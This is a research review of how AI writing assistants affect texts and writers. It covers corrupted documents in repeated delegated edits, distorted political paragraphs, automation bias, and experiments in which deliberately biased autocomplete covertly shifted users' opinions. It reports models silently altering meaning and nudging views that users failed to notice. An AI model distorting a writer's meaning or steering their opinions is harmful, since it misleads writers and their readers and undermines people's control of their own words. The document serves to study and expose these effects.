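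Small losses can add up to this because each edit starts from the damaged result of the one before. Suppose a model preserves 98.6% of a document at every interaction. After 20 interactions, the share that survives is

0.986²⁰ ≈ 0.75

A 1.4% loss would be hard to notice in any single edit, but after about 20 such edits a quarter of the document would be lost.

This calculation describes the average, but individual documents rarely decay so smoothly. Laban and colleagues found that models reproduced a document almost perfectly in most round trips and then lost 10 points or more in a single one. These large failures caused about 80% of the total damage. With Claude 4.6 Opus, about half of the tests included at least one. If the risk were the same in every round trip, a chance of only 6.6% each time would be enough to produce that figure:

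1 − (1 − 0.066)¹⁰ ≈ 0.50

So the main thing that accumulates is the risk of a serious failure, which makes two or three good edits weak evidence that a model can be trusted with the rest. Weaker models did damage mainly by deleting material, which a person might notice from the length of the document, while the best models mainly kept the material but introduced errors into it.

The results varied greatly by field and document length. Seventeen of the 19 models preserved Python code almost perfectly, but even Gemini 3.1 Pro reached the researchers' standard of 98 points in only 11 of the 52 fields. GPT-5.4 ended with 91.4 points on documents of about 1,000 tokens (words or fragments of words) and 59.9 on documents ten times as long. These results suggest that a short letter is much safer to hand over than a long report.

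In the main test, a model had to write out the whole document each time, so it could alter any part of it. The researchers also gave four models tools for reading files, writing files and running code, and scores fell by another 6 points on average. In *LLMs corrupt your documents when you delegate*, a Hacker News discussion of the paper, the commenter simonw objected that reading and writing whole files repeats the original problem with an extra step. The objection is partly right. The models could have used code to make targeted changes, but GPT-5.4 used this method alone in only 45% of its edits, and the researchers acknowledge that their tools were basic. Software that restricts a model to a specific list of replacements might do considerably better.

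Nobody reviewed the document between steps in DELEGATE-52, so in terms of control the setup was autonomous generation, even though the models were editing. The test measures the damage a reviewer would need to catch, not how much would remain after a review. Microsoft Research's May 2026 clarification, *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability*, stresses this point. It describes the benchmark as a stress test and adds that commercial products can reduce the errors with automatic checks and specialised tools.

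Models are also improving quickly. The 2024 model GPT-4o finished with 14.7 points, while GPT-5.4, released 16 months after the tested version of GPT-4o, finished with 71.5. Later benchmarks have begun to test whether models preserve content in ordinary office files. *WordInferBench* (November 2026) tests how well agents running models such as GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 edit Word documents. It scores separately whether they made the right change and whether they left everything else alone, because an agent can do exactly what someone asked and still damage a paragraph on another page.

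But automatic checks also make mistakes. *The Last Mile Is the File* (2026), which presents a similar test for office files, reports that its checker rejected one agent's answer, which contained the exact approved figure, because it compared that figure with a rounded one. A low score is therefore a reason to look at the document before concluding that the content is wrong.

### Where the law draws the line

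European law also distinguishes editing from generation, partly by whether the meaning changes. Article 50(2) of the European Union's AI Act requires companies that provide systems that generate text, images, audio or video to mark the output as artificially generated or manipulated, in a form that other software can detect. Systems are exempt to the extent that they perform "an assistive function for standard editing" or do not substantially alter the user's input or its meaning. The Act as adopted in 2024 applies this duty from 2 August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed giving systems already on the market more time to comply.

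Correcting "there" to "their" in the resident's letter is clearly exempt. Claude Haiku's edit of the student's conclusion is harder to classify, because the person asked for a grammar check, which sounds like standard editing, but the model reversed a comparison and added two claims. Because of the word "or" in the exemption, a provider could argue that grammar checking qualifies however much it changes the meaning. A regulator could reply that reversing an argument is not standard editing. The Act defines neither "standard editing" nor a substantial alteration, and an embedding score would be a poor way to decide.

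The same system can also make some edits that fall under the marking duty and others that don't. A chatbot may fix a comma in one request and rewrite the argument in the next, and its provider can't know in advance which it will do. Even when the duty applies, a machine-readable mark only lets a reader's software detect that AI was involved. The resident still has to read the letter to find out that her condition about deliveries is gone.

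## Do people notice and undo changes they did not want?

Semantic drift, such as the reversed comparison that Abdulhai and colleagues found in a grammar edit, does lasting harm only if the writer leaves it in. Defenders of AI writing tools often argue that the person has the last word and can correct whatever the model gets wrong. *Measuring and mitigating persona distortions from AI writing assistance* (Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026) tested that defence on a large scale. Its experiment on political paragraphs, mentioned earlier, measured what remains in a text after the writer has edited and approved it.

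### What writers approved

In the main study, 1,501 UK adults each gave their views on three propositions from a pool of 100, such as whether the UK should make COVID-19 vaccination compulsory. For each proposition, Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek V3 or a version of GPT-4o wrote a paragraph based on the writer's agreement rating, list of reasons or full paragraph. The researchers asked the writers to edit the AI's paragraph until it reflected their opinion, and then choose between that paragraph and their own.

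Writers edited the AI's paragraph in only 23% of cases, and most of their edits were minor. They preferred the AI's version in 63% of the 4,503 cases and their own in about 16%, and had no preference in the rest. They had already written their own paragraph, so convenience is unlikely to explain their preference for the AI's version.

10,017 other people rated the paragraphs without knowing that AI had written any of them. The main comparison included the writers' edits and left out cases where writers preferred their own paragraph, so it covers only AI text that someone might plausibly have sent. AI changed how writers came across on all 29 measures. On scales from 0 to 100, they seemed more extreme in their opinions (by 4.3 points), more confident (7.4), clearer (9.0) and more informative (22.7). They also seemed more optimistic and less angry. The odds that a reader would place the writer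 in a higher education bracket were about five times as high.

A writer proofreading one paragraph could hardly notice a shift of 4.3 points, an average that researchers needed thousands of ratings to measure. So people who didn't correct it weren't necessarily careless. But small shifts matter to someone who reads many texts, because they mostly go the same way. A council that received hundreds of AI-assisted letters about the bus lane could conclude that residents were more certain than they are, even if no letter looked wrong to the person who sent it.

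### A fuller input reduced the distortion

The size of the distortion depended heavily on what the model had to work from. These figures average the shifts on the 20 measures scored from 0 to 100, whichever direction each shift went:

| What the AI received | Average distortion, in points |
|---|---|
| The writer's rating | 10.2 |
| The writer's list of reasons | 9.8 |
| The writer's paragraph, to "improve" | 5.9 |
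| The writer's paragraph, to "rewrite" | 4.5 |

The distortion was roughly half as large when the model started from the person's own paragraph as when it started from a number, and this is the comparison most relevant to editing. Starting from a list of reasons helped very little. The model can get what someone thinks from such a list, but it has to supply the tone, confidence and emphasis itself, and those are much of what the readers were rating.

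Every writer had already written a full paragraph, whichever input the model received, so they all had a fresh record of their own view to check the AI's version against. They still edited fewer than 30% of the AI's paragraphs with each type of input. Giving the model the writer's paragraph therefore seems to have protected writers mainly by leaving the model less to make up, rather than by turning them into active editors. The usual case for human-first editing is that the draft guides the software and the person catches its mistakes. This experiment supports the first claim much better than the second.

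These figures are limited evidence about editing tools for two reasons. The model returned a whole new paragraph without marking its changes, and people might have corrected more if a tool had listed each one. The averages also combine welcome and unwelcome changes. A model asked to "improve" a paragraph is likely to make it clearer, and added clarity counts as distortion here, which may be why "improve" scored worse than "rewrite".

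### Were writers choosing better statements of their views?

The writers may have knowingly chosen the AI's version because it said what they meant better than they could. Of those who preferred it, 52% said that it reflected their opinion better than their own paragraph did.

Röttger and colleagues collected two kinds of evidence that test this reply. They asked the writers whether they would be okay with different effects of AI help, on a scale from 0 (strongly disagree) to 100 (strongly agree). Writers were okay with seeming clearer (80.8) and more informative (72.5). They were not okay with seeming more extreme (35.0), although the versions they approved did make them seem more extreme. They also did not want AI to change the emotions or social background that readers would infer from their writing.

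The researchers also asked writers some of the same questions about themselves that readers answered about them, such as how confident they were. Readers' impressions matched the writers' answers less well when AI had helped with the text. This result is more telling because the standard is not the writer's own paragraph. If the AI had merely removed clumsy wording that hid people's real views, the match should have improved.

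The reply is still partly persuasive. The comparison with self-descriptions is an overall result, so the AI's version may have been closer to how some writers saw themselves, or closer on particular points. It would help someone who is very confident but writes hesitantly, for example. A person can also dislike one effect of a text and still reasonably prefer it for its other qualities. The writers plainly valued the clarity, but it is uncertain whether they knew about the text's other effects.

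### Three attempted remedies

Röttger and colleagues repeated the experiment with 669 new writers and showed some of them a warning. Depending on the group, a pop-up said that AI tends to make writing clearer and more relevant, that it tends to make people's opinions seem more extreme and less open to change, or both. Writers had to acknowledge the warning before editing and again before choosing a version. None of the warnings reliably changed how often writers edited the AI's paragraph or preferred it to their own.

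The researchers conclude that ignorance is unlikely to explain why people accept distorted text, but this may go too far, because the warnings described only a general tendency. They didn't show writers which words made a particular paragraph more extreme. Writers may have ignored the warning because they were willing to accept the distortion, or they may have looked for it and found nothing. A test that highlighted the responsible phrases could distinguish between these explanations.

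The other remedies changed what the model produced. In a third experiment, with 769 writers and 2,543 readers, the AI always worked from the writer's list of reasons, because its effect on extremity had been strongest with that input. Without any remedy, it made writers seem 7.4 points more extreme. The researchers then added 113 words to the model's instructions that explained the problem and asked it to preserve the writer's stance. The effect fell to 6.2 points, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.08).

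Reranking worked better. The model wrote ten versions, and software chose one with the help of two reward models, which are programs that learn from people's ratings to score new text. One predicted what stance readers would see in each AI version, from 0 (strongly against) to 100 (strongly in favour). The other used the writer's list of reasons to predict the stance readers would have seen in the writer's own paragraph. If s is the predicted stance of an AI version and t is the predicted stance of the writer's paragraph, the difference in extremity is

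δ = |s − 50| − |t − 50|

The software multiplied the size of δ by 0.688 if the AI version was more extreme and by 0.448 if it was more moderate, then picked the version with the lowest result. The weights reflect how many writers in the main study had objected to each kind of change. Suppose the writer's own paragraph would score 70, which is 20 points from the middle:

| AI version | Predicted stance | δ | Penalty |
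|---|---|---|---|
| A | 82 | +12 | 8.3 |
| B | 73 | +3 | 2.1 |
| C | 66 | −4 | 1.8 |

The software would choose C, even though B is slightly closer to the writer's stance, because more people mind seeming too extreme than too moderate. The formula compares the strength of opinions but ignores their direction, so a version that scored 30, arguing the opposite case just as firmly, would receive no penalty. A model working from someone's reasons would rarely write such a version.

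Reranking cut the effect on extremity from 7.4 points to 3.4. The predictions were typically off by about 6 points for the AI's paragraphs and 9 for the writers' own, so the method worked on average but could still choose badly for an individual.

Reranking also reduced how often writers preferred the AI's version, from 58.9% of cases to 48.8%. The versions that seemed less extreme also tended to seem less confident and less clear, and reranking removed about 27% of the AI's boost to each. Readers evidently take firmness and clarity as signs of a strong opinion, so it is hard to make a text seem less extreme without making it seem less confident and clear. Röttger and colleagues point out that companies therefore have little reason to offer a more faithful assistant, since their customers would like it less.

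Writers' preference may have dropped because they missed the clarity, so the drop doesn't show that they wanted to seem extreme. The experiments also didn't test how people behave when they have more at stake than a payment for taking part. Someone writing to an employer or a court might read the AI's paragraph much more closely.

### Automation bias

Researchers studied people's failure to correct machines long before chatbots existed. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines automation bias as the tendency to rely too much on automated output and discount information that contradicts it. This bias can lead a writer to accept a bad edit (an error of commission) or to miss a mistake because the software did not flag it (an error of omission).

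The usual explanation is that people have limited attention and spend less of it on tasks a machine seems to be handling, especially when they have a lot else to do. Parasuraman and Manzey argued this in a 2010 review of research in aviation, medicine and the military, which *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) summarises. It makes sense to check a reliable source less often, so on this account automation bias isn't quite laziness. The same pressure on attention affects programmers who have to approve a coding agent's actions one after another.

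A medical experiment shows how strong the effect can be. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on a standard scale, with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

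| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but the most experienced group still got more than half of the misleading cases wrong. The researchers invented the suggestions, and a real product might be wrong less often or in more obvious ways, so the figures do not directly apply to hospitals.

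People do not always defer to AI. In an identification task, *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared people at the United States Military Academy with members of the public. Participants gave their own answer before seeing advice. Both groups rejected correct advice significantly more often than they switched to incorrect advice. Committing to an answer first may have made them harder to sway, which would favour human-first editing. But they could also see at once when the AI disagreed with them, because its answer was different. Röttger's writers had committed themselves to a whole paragraph, but they had no such clear sign of disagreement, because the AI's version took the same side in smoother and slightly stronger words.

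*Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) found that people were also more likely to accept an AI's wrong figures if rejecting them meant supplying the right ones. Its 2,784 participants checked carbon emissions figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from company reports. Some only had to say whether a figure was wrong, while others also had to correct it. Bonuses for accuracy had no consistent effect. People's attitudes to AI, surveyed a week earlier, predicted performance better than anything else, and sceptics caught more of the errors.

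A writer can accept an AI's sentence in a letter by doing nothing, but to reject it she may have to think of a better one, which can take more work than correcting a number. To remove an unwanted change, she has to read the passage attentively, recognise the problem, and decide that it is worth fixing. Suppose, using invented rates, that she succeeds at these steps 80%, 60% and 80% of the time. She would then remove only 0.8 × 0.6 × 0.8, or about 38%, of the unwanted changes. Most of them can therefore remain even if she usually succeeds at each step.

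### Anchoring on a fluent draft

Anchoring is the tendency to stay too close to a starting point. Unlike automation bias, it does not require trust in machines, and a bad first guess from a colleague or from oneself can have the same effect. A person who revises a draft starts with its structure, reasons and emphasis, and changes what strikes her as wrong. She is unlikely to ask of each sentence whether she would have written it. The translators who stayed close to Google's version when post-editing were probably anchoring. Beck and colleagues cite evidence that people anchor more strongly on an AI's suggestion when they have less time to decide, as they often do when they turn to an AI to save time.

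People edit a draft less when it reads well. In *Accepted with Minor Revisions*, Hazra, Majumder and colleagues (2025) asked researchers to edit abstracts of scientific papers and paid them more if reviewers accepted the edited version. Some researchers received an abstract written by a person, and others received one written by AI. When they were not told the source, they changed the AI's abstracts less, often because they found them more readable. They could not have been deferring to a machine, because they did not know AI was involved.

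Reviewers accepted the two kinds of abstract at similar rates, so editors may have changed the AI's versions less because those versions needed less work, not because the editors checked them poorly. When the editors knew the source, the gap in editing closed, mainly because they changed the human-written abstracts less. They may have been more reluctant to change a colleague's prose than text of unknown origin.

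However, fluency is a poor guide to whether the content is right. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* describes a small experiment by Kaur and colleagues in which 49 health professionals rated ten replies to patients by GPT-3.5 and ten by doctors. The AI's replies scored significantly higher for readability and empathy, but not for accuracy or relevance. Before AI, a muddled sentence was often a sign of muddled thinking, which helped readers decide where to look harder, but a model's mistakes read as smoothly as the rest of its text.

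### When professionals check a draft

Doctors who answer patients' messages have more reason to check AI drafts than people in a writing experiment do. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* covers 35 studies of AI-drafted replies. In live trials, clinicians made little use of the drafts, and nearly all drafts needed editing before being sent. Many clinicians felt the drafts reduced their burden, but measured time savings were inconsistent. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) reports that errors and unnecessary details added to physicians' editing in a large study of a portal that drafts their replies.

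This is much more editing than when people left 77% of paragraphs untouched. A doctor knows the patient, has the medical record, and is accountable for the reply. But a high rate of editing does not prove good oversight, because a doctor who cuts two wordy sentences may still miss a wrong dose. And if careful checking takes as long as writing the reply, the draft saves no time, which gives the doctor a reason to check less.

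Review can work very well when there is something definite to compare the text with. *For the record*, a review of software that writes clinical notes, reports that human review cut clinically significant errors in notes made by speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%. Speech recognition is meant to transcribe what someone said, so each word is either right or wrong. The paper also warns that omissions may be particularly hard to catch, since the reader has to notice that something is missing without a faulty sentence to point to it.

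### Does understanding the tool help?

If people check badly because they do not know how the software works, training should help. Rismani, Blodgett and colleagues tested this in *From Use to Oversight* (2026) with 48 people who had little experience of AI writing tools. Half watched a four-minute video on how to use a writing assistant. The other half watched a nine-minute video that also explained how the assistant produced its suggestions. The researchers call an understanding of how to use the tool a functional mental model, and an understanding of how it works a structural mental model.

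Everyone then had up to 20 minutes to write a cover letter for a customer service job. When they pressed Tab, the assistant offered up to five ways to continue. The researchers had put a grammar or spelling mistake in two of every five suggestions, so someone choosing at random would have picked a flawed one about 40% of the time.

| Measure | Shown how to use it | Also shown how it works |
|---|---|---|
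| Share of accepted suggestions that contained a planted mistake | 14.6% | 22.6% |
| Flawed suggestions accepted, per 300 words | 1.8 | 3.3 |
| Ownership, out of 5 | 3.95 | 3.93 |

Both groups did better than chance, but the group that knew more about the system did worse and ended up with more mistakes in their letters. Rismani and colleagues suggest that the explanation may have led people to trust the tool too much by making it seem more competent.

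The evidence for that is thin. The difference in the first row is not statistically significant (p = 0.084). The second is (p = 0.015), but it comes from an exploratory analysis that the researchers did not correct for multiple comparisons. In a pilot with eight people, the result went the other way, with 22% flawed suggestions among those shown only how to use the tool and 11% among the rest. The group with the longer video also had fewer native English speakers, and adjusting for this weakened the second result (p = 0.073). Tiredness could also explain the differences. After the nine-minute video, a fifth of that group gave the wrong answer when asked whether the assistant used AI, while everyone in the other group answered correctly. The safest conclusion is that a short lesson in how a model works did not make people better at checking it.

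The results for felt control are clearer, with both groups reporting similarly high control. In interviews, people said they felt in control because they could decide when to ask for a suggestion and could refuse or remove it. One said, "I always had the ability to go back and erase what I didn't like". All of them said they had noticed mistakes in the suggestions, and nobody described leaving one in, although, judging from the logs, some people apparently did. Being able to correct the text kept their sense of control high whether or not they corrected it.

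### Checking text against an intention

Misspellings are among the easiest mistakes to check for, because a dictionary gives the correct spelling. But a writer checking whether a text says what she meant may have only her own sense of what she meant to compare it with.

*Can You Make It Sound Like You?* (Baumler, Bao and colleagues, 2026) describes the experiment with wedding vows and apologies, in which people thought their edited AI drafts sounded like them although the style remained closer to the AI's. Participants had first listed some details for the AI to include, and they reported correcting facts in about 31% of the drafts. One replaced "Zoom" with "WhatsApp video call". They had a definite fact in mind and could see that the draft contradicted it. But few people have an equally definite idea of how long their sentences are or how often they hedge. Participants' judgements of how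 far a text sounded like them agreed only weakly with the software's measurements (r = 0.24).

Baumler and colleagues suggest that people may look for well-known signs of AI writing, such as dashes or the word "delve", and overlook the rest. They also suggest that the software may detect features the writers do not care about, which would not be a problem. The software had only two samples of each person's unaided writing for comparison, and these were on different subjects. But even if the writers were right about their style, the contrast with facts remains, in that people corrected what they could compare with something specific.

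An opinion is often less specific than a fact. Suppose the resident had not written her two sentences about the bus lane, and had only told an AI to write a letter supporting the lane but mentioning deliveries. She knows which side she is on and what worries her, but she has not decided how sure she is, whether lost parking is a serious objection or a passing remark, or what would change her mind. The AI has to decide all of this to write the letter. When she reads it, she has no earlier decisions to compare it with, so she is likely to ask herself the easier question of whether she disagrees with anything.

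That is a much weaker test. The letter might say that the bus lane will make the street safer for children. She does not disagree, so she leaves the sentence in, and the council counts child safety among her reasons even though she had never thought of it.

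## Can suggestions change what the writer thinks?

A sentence the writer never planned can influence her as well as her readers. The resident who leaves the suggested point about child safety in her letter may come to believe that it is one of her reasons for wanting the bus lane. Most research on whether this happens concerns inline suggestions, which can appear before a writer has worked out her own view.

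### Reading before thinking

Suppose a writer types "I support the bus lane because" and pauses, and the AI suggests "it will make the street safer for children." She had not considered this argument, and accepting it is easier than finding her own reason. If she accepts it, she has stated it as her view. According to self-perception theory, people partly work out what they believe from what they have said and done, so making the argument may strengthen her belief in it.

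For *Reactive Writers* (2026), Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues interviewed 19 people who had just written a post about whether social media is good for society. Participants had written with an inline assistant that the researchers had biased for or against social media. The researchers replayed each session on screen and asked what the person had been thinking as each suggestion appeared. Suggestions often appeared while people were still framing a sentence, and one participant said, "Well, now I'm not thinking about what I'm writing. I'm reading the sentence."

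The researchers concluded that people had largely shifted from asking themselves what they thought to asking whether they agreed with the suggestion. One participant had planned to write mostly about the benefits of social media but accepted critical suggestions because they "weren't wrong". Another read the first few suggestions in full, then began accepting them with Tab before reaching the end. Even refused suggestions could change the post. One participant disliked the assistant's positive claims and began writing rebuttals to them.

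Participants still felt in control because they could reject or rewrite anything, but they could not choose which ideas the assistant suggested. One participant, unsure that the benefits outweighed the harms, deleted "overall" from "overall, social media is good for society" and kept the rest of the claim.

In human-first editing, the writer chooses her reasons before the AI does anything. She should therefore notice more easily if the AI adds a line about child safety, though the argument may still persuade her.

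### The 2023 experiment

Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues ran the founding experiment, reported in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023). They asked 1,506 Americans to write at least five sentences in a mock Reddit discussion on whether social media is good for society. They randomly assigned participants to write alone, with an assistant biased in favour of social media, or with one biased against it.

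The assistant ran on GPT-3, with a hidden instruction to explain why social media was either good or bad for society. The researchers repeated the instruction just before the writer's latest sentence, because otherwise the model followed the writer's opinion when the writer argued strongly for the other side. A suggestion appeared letter by letter about 1.5 seconds after the writer paused, and the writer could accept it one word at a time.

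A separate group of 500 judges labelled the opinion in each sentence of the posts. People with the favourable assistant were about twice as likely as those writing alone to argue that social media is good, and people with the critical assistant were about twice as likely to argue that it is bad. The researchers also scored each sentence from −1 (bad for society) to 1 (good for society). The average post in each assisted group differed by about 0.29 from the average post written alone. Dividing by the standard deviation, which measures how widely the posts varied, gives a standard measure of effect size:

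d = 0.29 ÷ 0.58 = 0.5

After the writing task, participants answered a survey question on whether social media is good for society. Of those who had written alone, 35% said yes, compared with 45% of those who had used the favourable assistant. The effect on these answers was 0.22 standard deviations for the favourable assistant and 0.19 for the critical one, less than half the effect on the posts. If opinions follow a normal curve, an effect of 0.22 means there is about a 56% chance that a random user of the favourable assistant would have a more positive view than a random person who wrote alone. With no effect, the chance would be 50%.

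Paid participants might have accepted suggestions just to finish sooner, without meaning what they wrote. Jakesch and colleagues found that this explained part of the effect on the posts. The difference from the control group was 0.38 among people who finished in under 160 seconds and 0.20 among those who took four to six minutes. People chose their own pace, though, so slower writers may have differed in other ways too. Most people did not accept text blindly. On average, they wrote 63% of their sentences entirely themselves and took 11.5% entirely from the assistant. The survey is better evidence against the convenience explanation, because it offered no suggestions to accept.

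Few participants noticed that the assistant's suggestions favored one side. Among those who seemed to share the assistant's opinion, only 10% said its suggestions were not balanced and reasonable. Among those who seemed to disagree with it, 30% did, but more than half still called the suggestions balanced. These groupings are approximate because the researchers asked participants only afterwards what they had thought before writing, and the assistant had influenced those answers too. The researchers didn't ask beforehand because they worried that stating an opinion would commit people to it. This problem doesn't affect the main comparison, which relies on random assignment.

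Bhat and colleagues later analysed 1,291 of the same writing sessions. Text accepted from the assistant made up about 31% of the average post, but people with an assistant finished only about 7.5% sooner, because they spent much of the time reading suggestions. People who saw at least one suggestion on a topic, such as loneliness, had almost four times the odds of writing about it. The odds were still 1.65 times as high when only the words people wrote themselves were counted.

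Those ratios probably overstate the assistant's influence. Its suggestions continued what the writer had already typed, so someone who brought up loneliness was likely to get suggestions about loneliness. The comparison between randomly assigned groups is more convincing. People with the critical assistant wrote more about addiction, bullying and loneliness than people without AI did, while people with the favourable one wrote more about global connections, friends and family.

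### Contested issues and failed warnings

*Biased AI writing assistants shift users' attitudes on societal issues* (Williams-Ceci, Jakesch, Naaman and colleagues, March 2026) reports two further experiments. Dolan describes both in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (2026). In one, 1,485 people wrote about standardised testing in education. One group wrote alone, another received inline AI suggestions of about 24 words that favoured testing, and a third read a list of the AI's arguments before writing without suggestions.

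On a five-point scale, people who received suggestions were nearly half a point closer to the AI's position than people who wrote alone. The suggestions had a stronger effect than the list of arguments, so new information can't explain the whole shift. The timing of the arguments may have mattered, but the suggestions also fitted the sentence the person was writing, and the person could add them to the essay with one keystroke.

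The shift appeared even among the roughly 30% of people who accepted no suggestions. Self-perception theory does not easily explain this if it requires people to adopt the AI's words as their own. Williams-Ceci suggests that merely seeing the suggestions may be enough to cause the shift. Reading arguments for one side may make them easier to recall when a person is asked for an opinion. People who refused every suggestion were a self-selected group, but many of them probably disagreed with the AI, which makes a shift towards its position more surprising.

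The other experiment corrected the main weakness of the 2023 study by recording people's opinions weeks before they wrote. Its 1,097 participants each wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for people with felony convictions, genetically modified organisms or fracking. Suggestions from the GPT-4 assistant leaned liberal on some topics and conservative on others. In an example from Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, a participant typed "In my view", and the assistant suggested that the death penalty should be illegal because it violates the constitutional ban on cruel and unusual punishment. People with the assistant moved from their earlier opinions towards the position it suggested, while people without it did not.

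The researchers warned some participants about the bias before they wrote and told others about it afterwards. Neither approach reduced the shift. "Nothing helped", Mor Naaman told Scientific American in *AI autocomplete doesn't just change how you write*. Röttger's warnings about distorted paragraphs also did not change what writers approved.

A writer who is warned that suggestions lean one way still doesn't know which arguments they leave out, and the warning gives her no rebuttal to the arguments she has read. A participant who was convinced by the argument that the death penalty is cruel and unusual punishment could reasonably stay convinced after learning about the bias, because the argument's merit doesn't depend on who raised it. To judge it properly, she would also need the best arguments on the other side. Showing her those next to the suggestion might work better than a warning,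 and Williams-Ceci also wonders whether a remedy needs to appear alongside the biased text.

In all the experiments, which covered six topics and more than 4,000 people, participants' views shifted in the direction of the assistant's bias. But the experiments measured only the short-term effects of a deliberately biased assistant. Jakesch and colleagues thought the shift in their study was probably temporary and no greater than people ordinarily experience from advertising. The 2023 and 2026 papers share several authors, and a search for work from 2025 and 2026 found neither a replication by an unconnected team nor a failed replication.

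### Drift without a deliberate tilt

A writing assistant can lean one way by default, even though companies don't usually tell it to take a side. In *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2024) asked 60 Indians and 58 Americans to write four short texts in English. Three were about a favourite food, festival or holiday, and public figure, and the fourth was a request to their boss for two weeks' leave. About half of the participants had inline suggestions from GPT-4o, which had no instruction to favour any culture.

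The assistant's first food suggestion to Indian participants was always pizza or sushi, and its first festival suggestion was always Christmas. AI made texts by Indians and Americans on the same subject more alike, raising their average cosine similarity from 0.48 to 0.54. The researchers also compared each country's AI-assisted writing with the other country's unaided writing. AI shifted Indians' writing towards Americans' unaided style (d = 0.22) more than it shifted Americans' writing towards Indians' (d = 0.12).

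The researchers also trained a program to guess whether an Indian or an American had written each text. It was right for 90.6% of texts written without AI and 83.5% of those written with it. For the emails alone, which rarely mention food or festivals, accuracy dropped from 82.9% to 60%. Always guessing "Indian" would have been right about 55% of the time in the group with AI.

The content could also become more generic. Without AI, one participant described celebrating Diwali by worshipping the goddess Laxmi and lighting earthen lamps. With AI, another described gifts, family gatherings and "happiness and warmth". Writing about biryani without AI, a participant mentioned a Malabar recipe with nutmeg, served with raita, lemon pickle and date chutney, while a participant using AI praised the dish's "rich flavors and spices". Different people wrote these texts, so they illustrate the pattern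 but don't show how AI changed any one person's writing.

Some of the convergence is close to automatic, because Indian participants took about 53% of their text from the assistant, and texts that draw heavily on the same model tend to resemble each other. The statistical tests also make the results look more certain than they are, because they treated 6,960 pairs of texts as independent observations even though the same texts appeared in many pairs.

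The study did not test whether anyone's tastes changed. Three of the 36 Indian participants with AI suggestions named sushi as their favourite food, compared with none of the 24 without them, but these numbers are too small to show an effect. Christmas was almost equally popular in both groups. Someone may also accept "sushi" to finish a paid task while still preferring biryani.

The researchers also found that the model's suggestions became more Indian once the writer had given some Indian context. Similarly, GPT-3's suggestions had tended to match the writer's opinion when the writer argued strongly for it. So writing more before the AI contributes leaves less for its defaults to fill in, as happened when Röttger's models worked from a full paragraph.

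### Does asking for a suggestion change its effect?

A tool could avoid interrupting people by waiting until they ask for help. *The Future of AI-Assisted Writing* (Alves Pereira, Komarlu and Mobeirek, 2023) calls unrequested suggestions "push" and requested ones "pull". The researchers divided 16 students between the two and had each student write a complaint about old computers and a request for funding for a university building.

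| Task and type of suggestion | Share accepted | Median ownership, out of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Complaint, push | 35.2% | 5 |
| Complaint, pull | 54.0% | 3.5 |
| Funding request, push | 40.9% | 4.5 |
| Funding request, pull | 62.5% | 4 |

Students accepted more of the suggestions they had asked for but felt less ownership of the result. The length of the suggestions could explain the difference in ownership, because the tool that waited for a request used GPT-3 to write several sentences, while the tool that made suggestions unprompted was Google's Smart Compose, which offers a few words at a time. Length could also affect persuasion. *When Stereotypes GTG* (2024), a study of single-word suggestions, notes earlier evidence that longer suggestions may have more effect on the opinions people express.

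Alves Pereira and colleagues did not measure changes in opinion, so their study can't show whether asking for a suggestion makes it less persuasive. It could, because a writer who asks has had time to think first. But writers often ask because they have run out of ideas, which may make them more willing to accept someone else's. Several students with the pull tool used it for inspiration when they were stuck. A better test would offer writers the same sentences with and without a request, then survey their opinions.

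### Don't all co-authors persuade?

A colleague or an encyclopedia can also change a writer's mind, and people often want this to happen. If the resident reads that bus lanes make streets safer for children, checks the claim and adopts it, she has learned something without losing control of her opinions. The list of arguments in the 2026 study, the closest thing to a reference book in these experiments, had less effect than the inline suggestions. None of the experiments compared the AI with a human co-author, so they can't show that it is more persuasive than a person, who might have had as much effect by finishing the writer's sentences in the same way.

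The main arguments for treating AI differently from a colleague concern scale and awareness. A colleague influences a few people, and another colleague may push them the other way. Millions of people can receive suggestions from one model, and if it leans in one direction, their individual shifts will add up instead of cancelling out. People also know that a colleague has opinions, but they may not notice a model's bias. About three-quarters of the people in the 2026 experiments called the biased suggestions reasonable and balanced, according to Science News. In the 2023 study, people rated the assistant as knowledgeable even when it contradicted them.

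AI's influence on writers can also reach their readers. Röttger and colleagues asked 7,996 people how much they agreed with political propositions before and after reading a paragraph about each one. AI-assisted paragraphs moved readers 1.41 points further on a 100-point scale than paragraphs people had written alone. The difference was 2.87 points when AI had greatly changed how the writer came across, and was not significant when AI had changed this only a little.

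The argument from scale depends on assumptions that nobody has tested. Naaman points out that 20,000 people in Pennsylvania could be enough to decide an election, but a change of opinion in a survey right after writing isn't the same as a changed vote. The effect would have to last, and people would have to keep using assistants with the same lean. Competition between companies could weaken the effect if their models lean in different directions, but the three models that Röttger and colleagues tested mostly changed readers' impressions in the same direction.

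### An opinionated editor

To compare editing with inline suggestions properly, researchers would need to give people an AI editor biased towards one view to use on drafts they had already finished, then survey their opinions. A search found no such experiment. In the study by Röttger and colleagues, some writers gave the AI a full paragraph, but the researchers did not report whether the writers' opinions changed afterwards. Abdulhai and colleagues found that models' revisions tended to make student essays more supportive of self-driving cars. However, the students had written the essays years earlier and had no part in the revisions, so the revisions could not have influenced their opinions.

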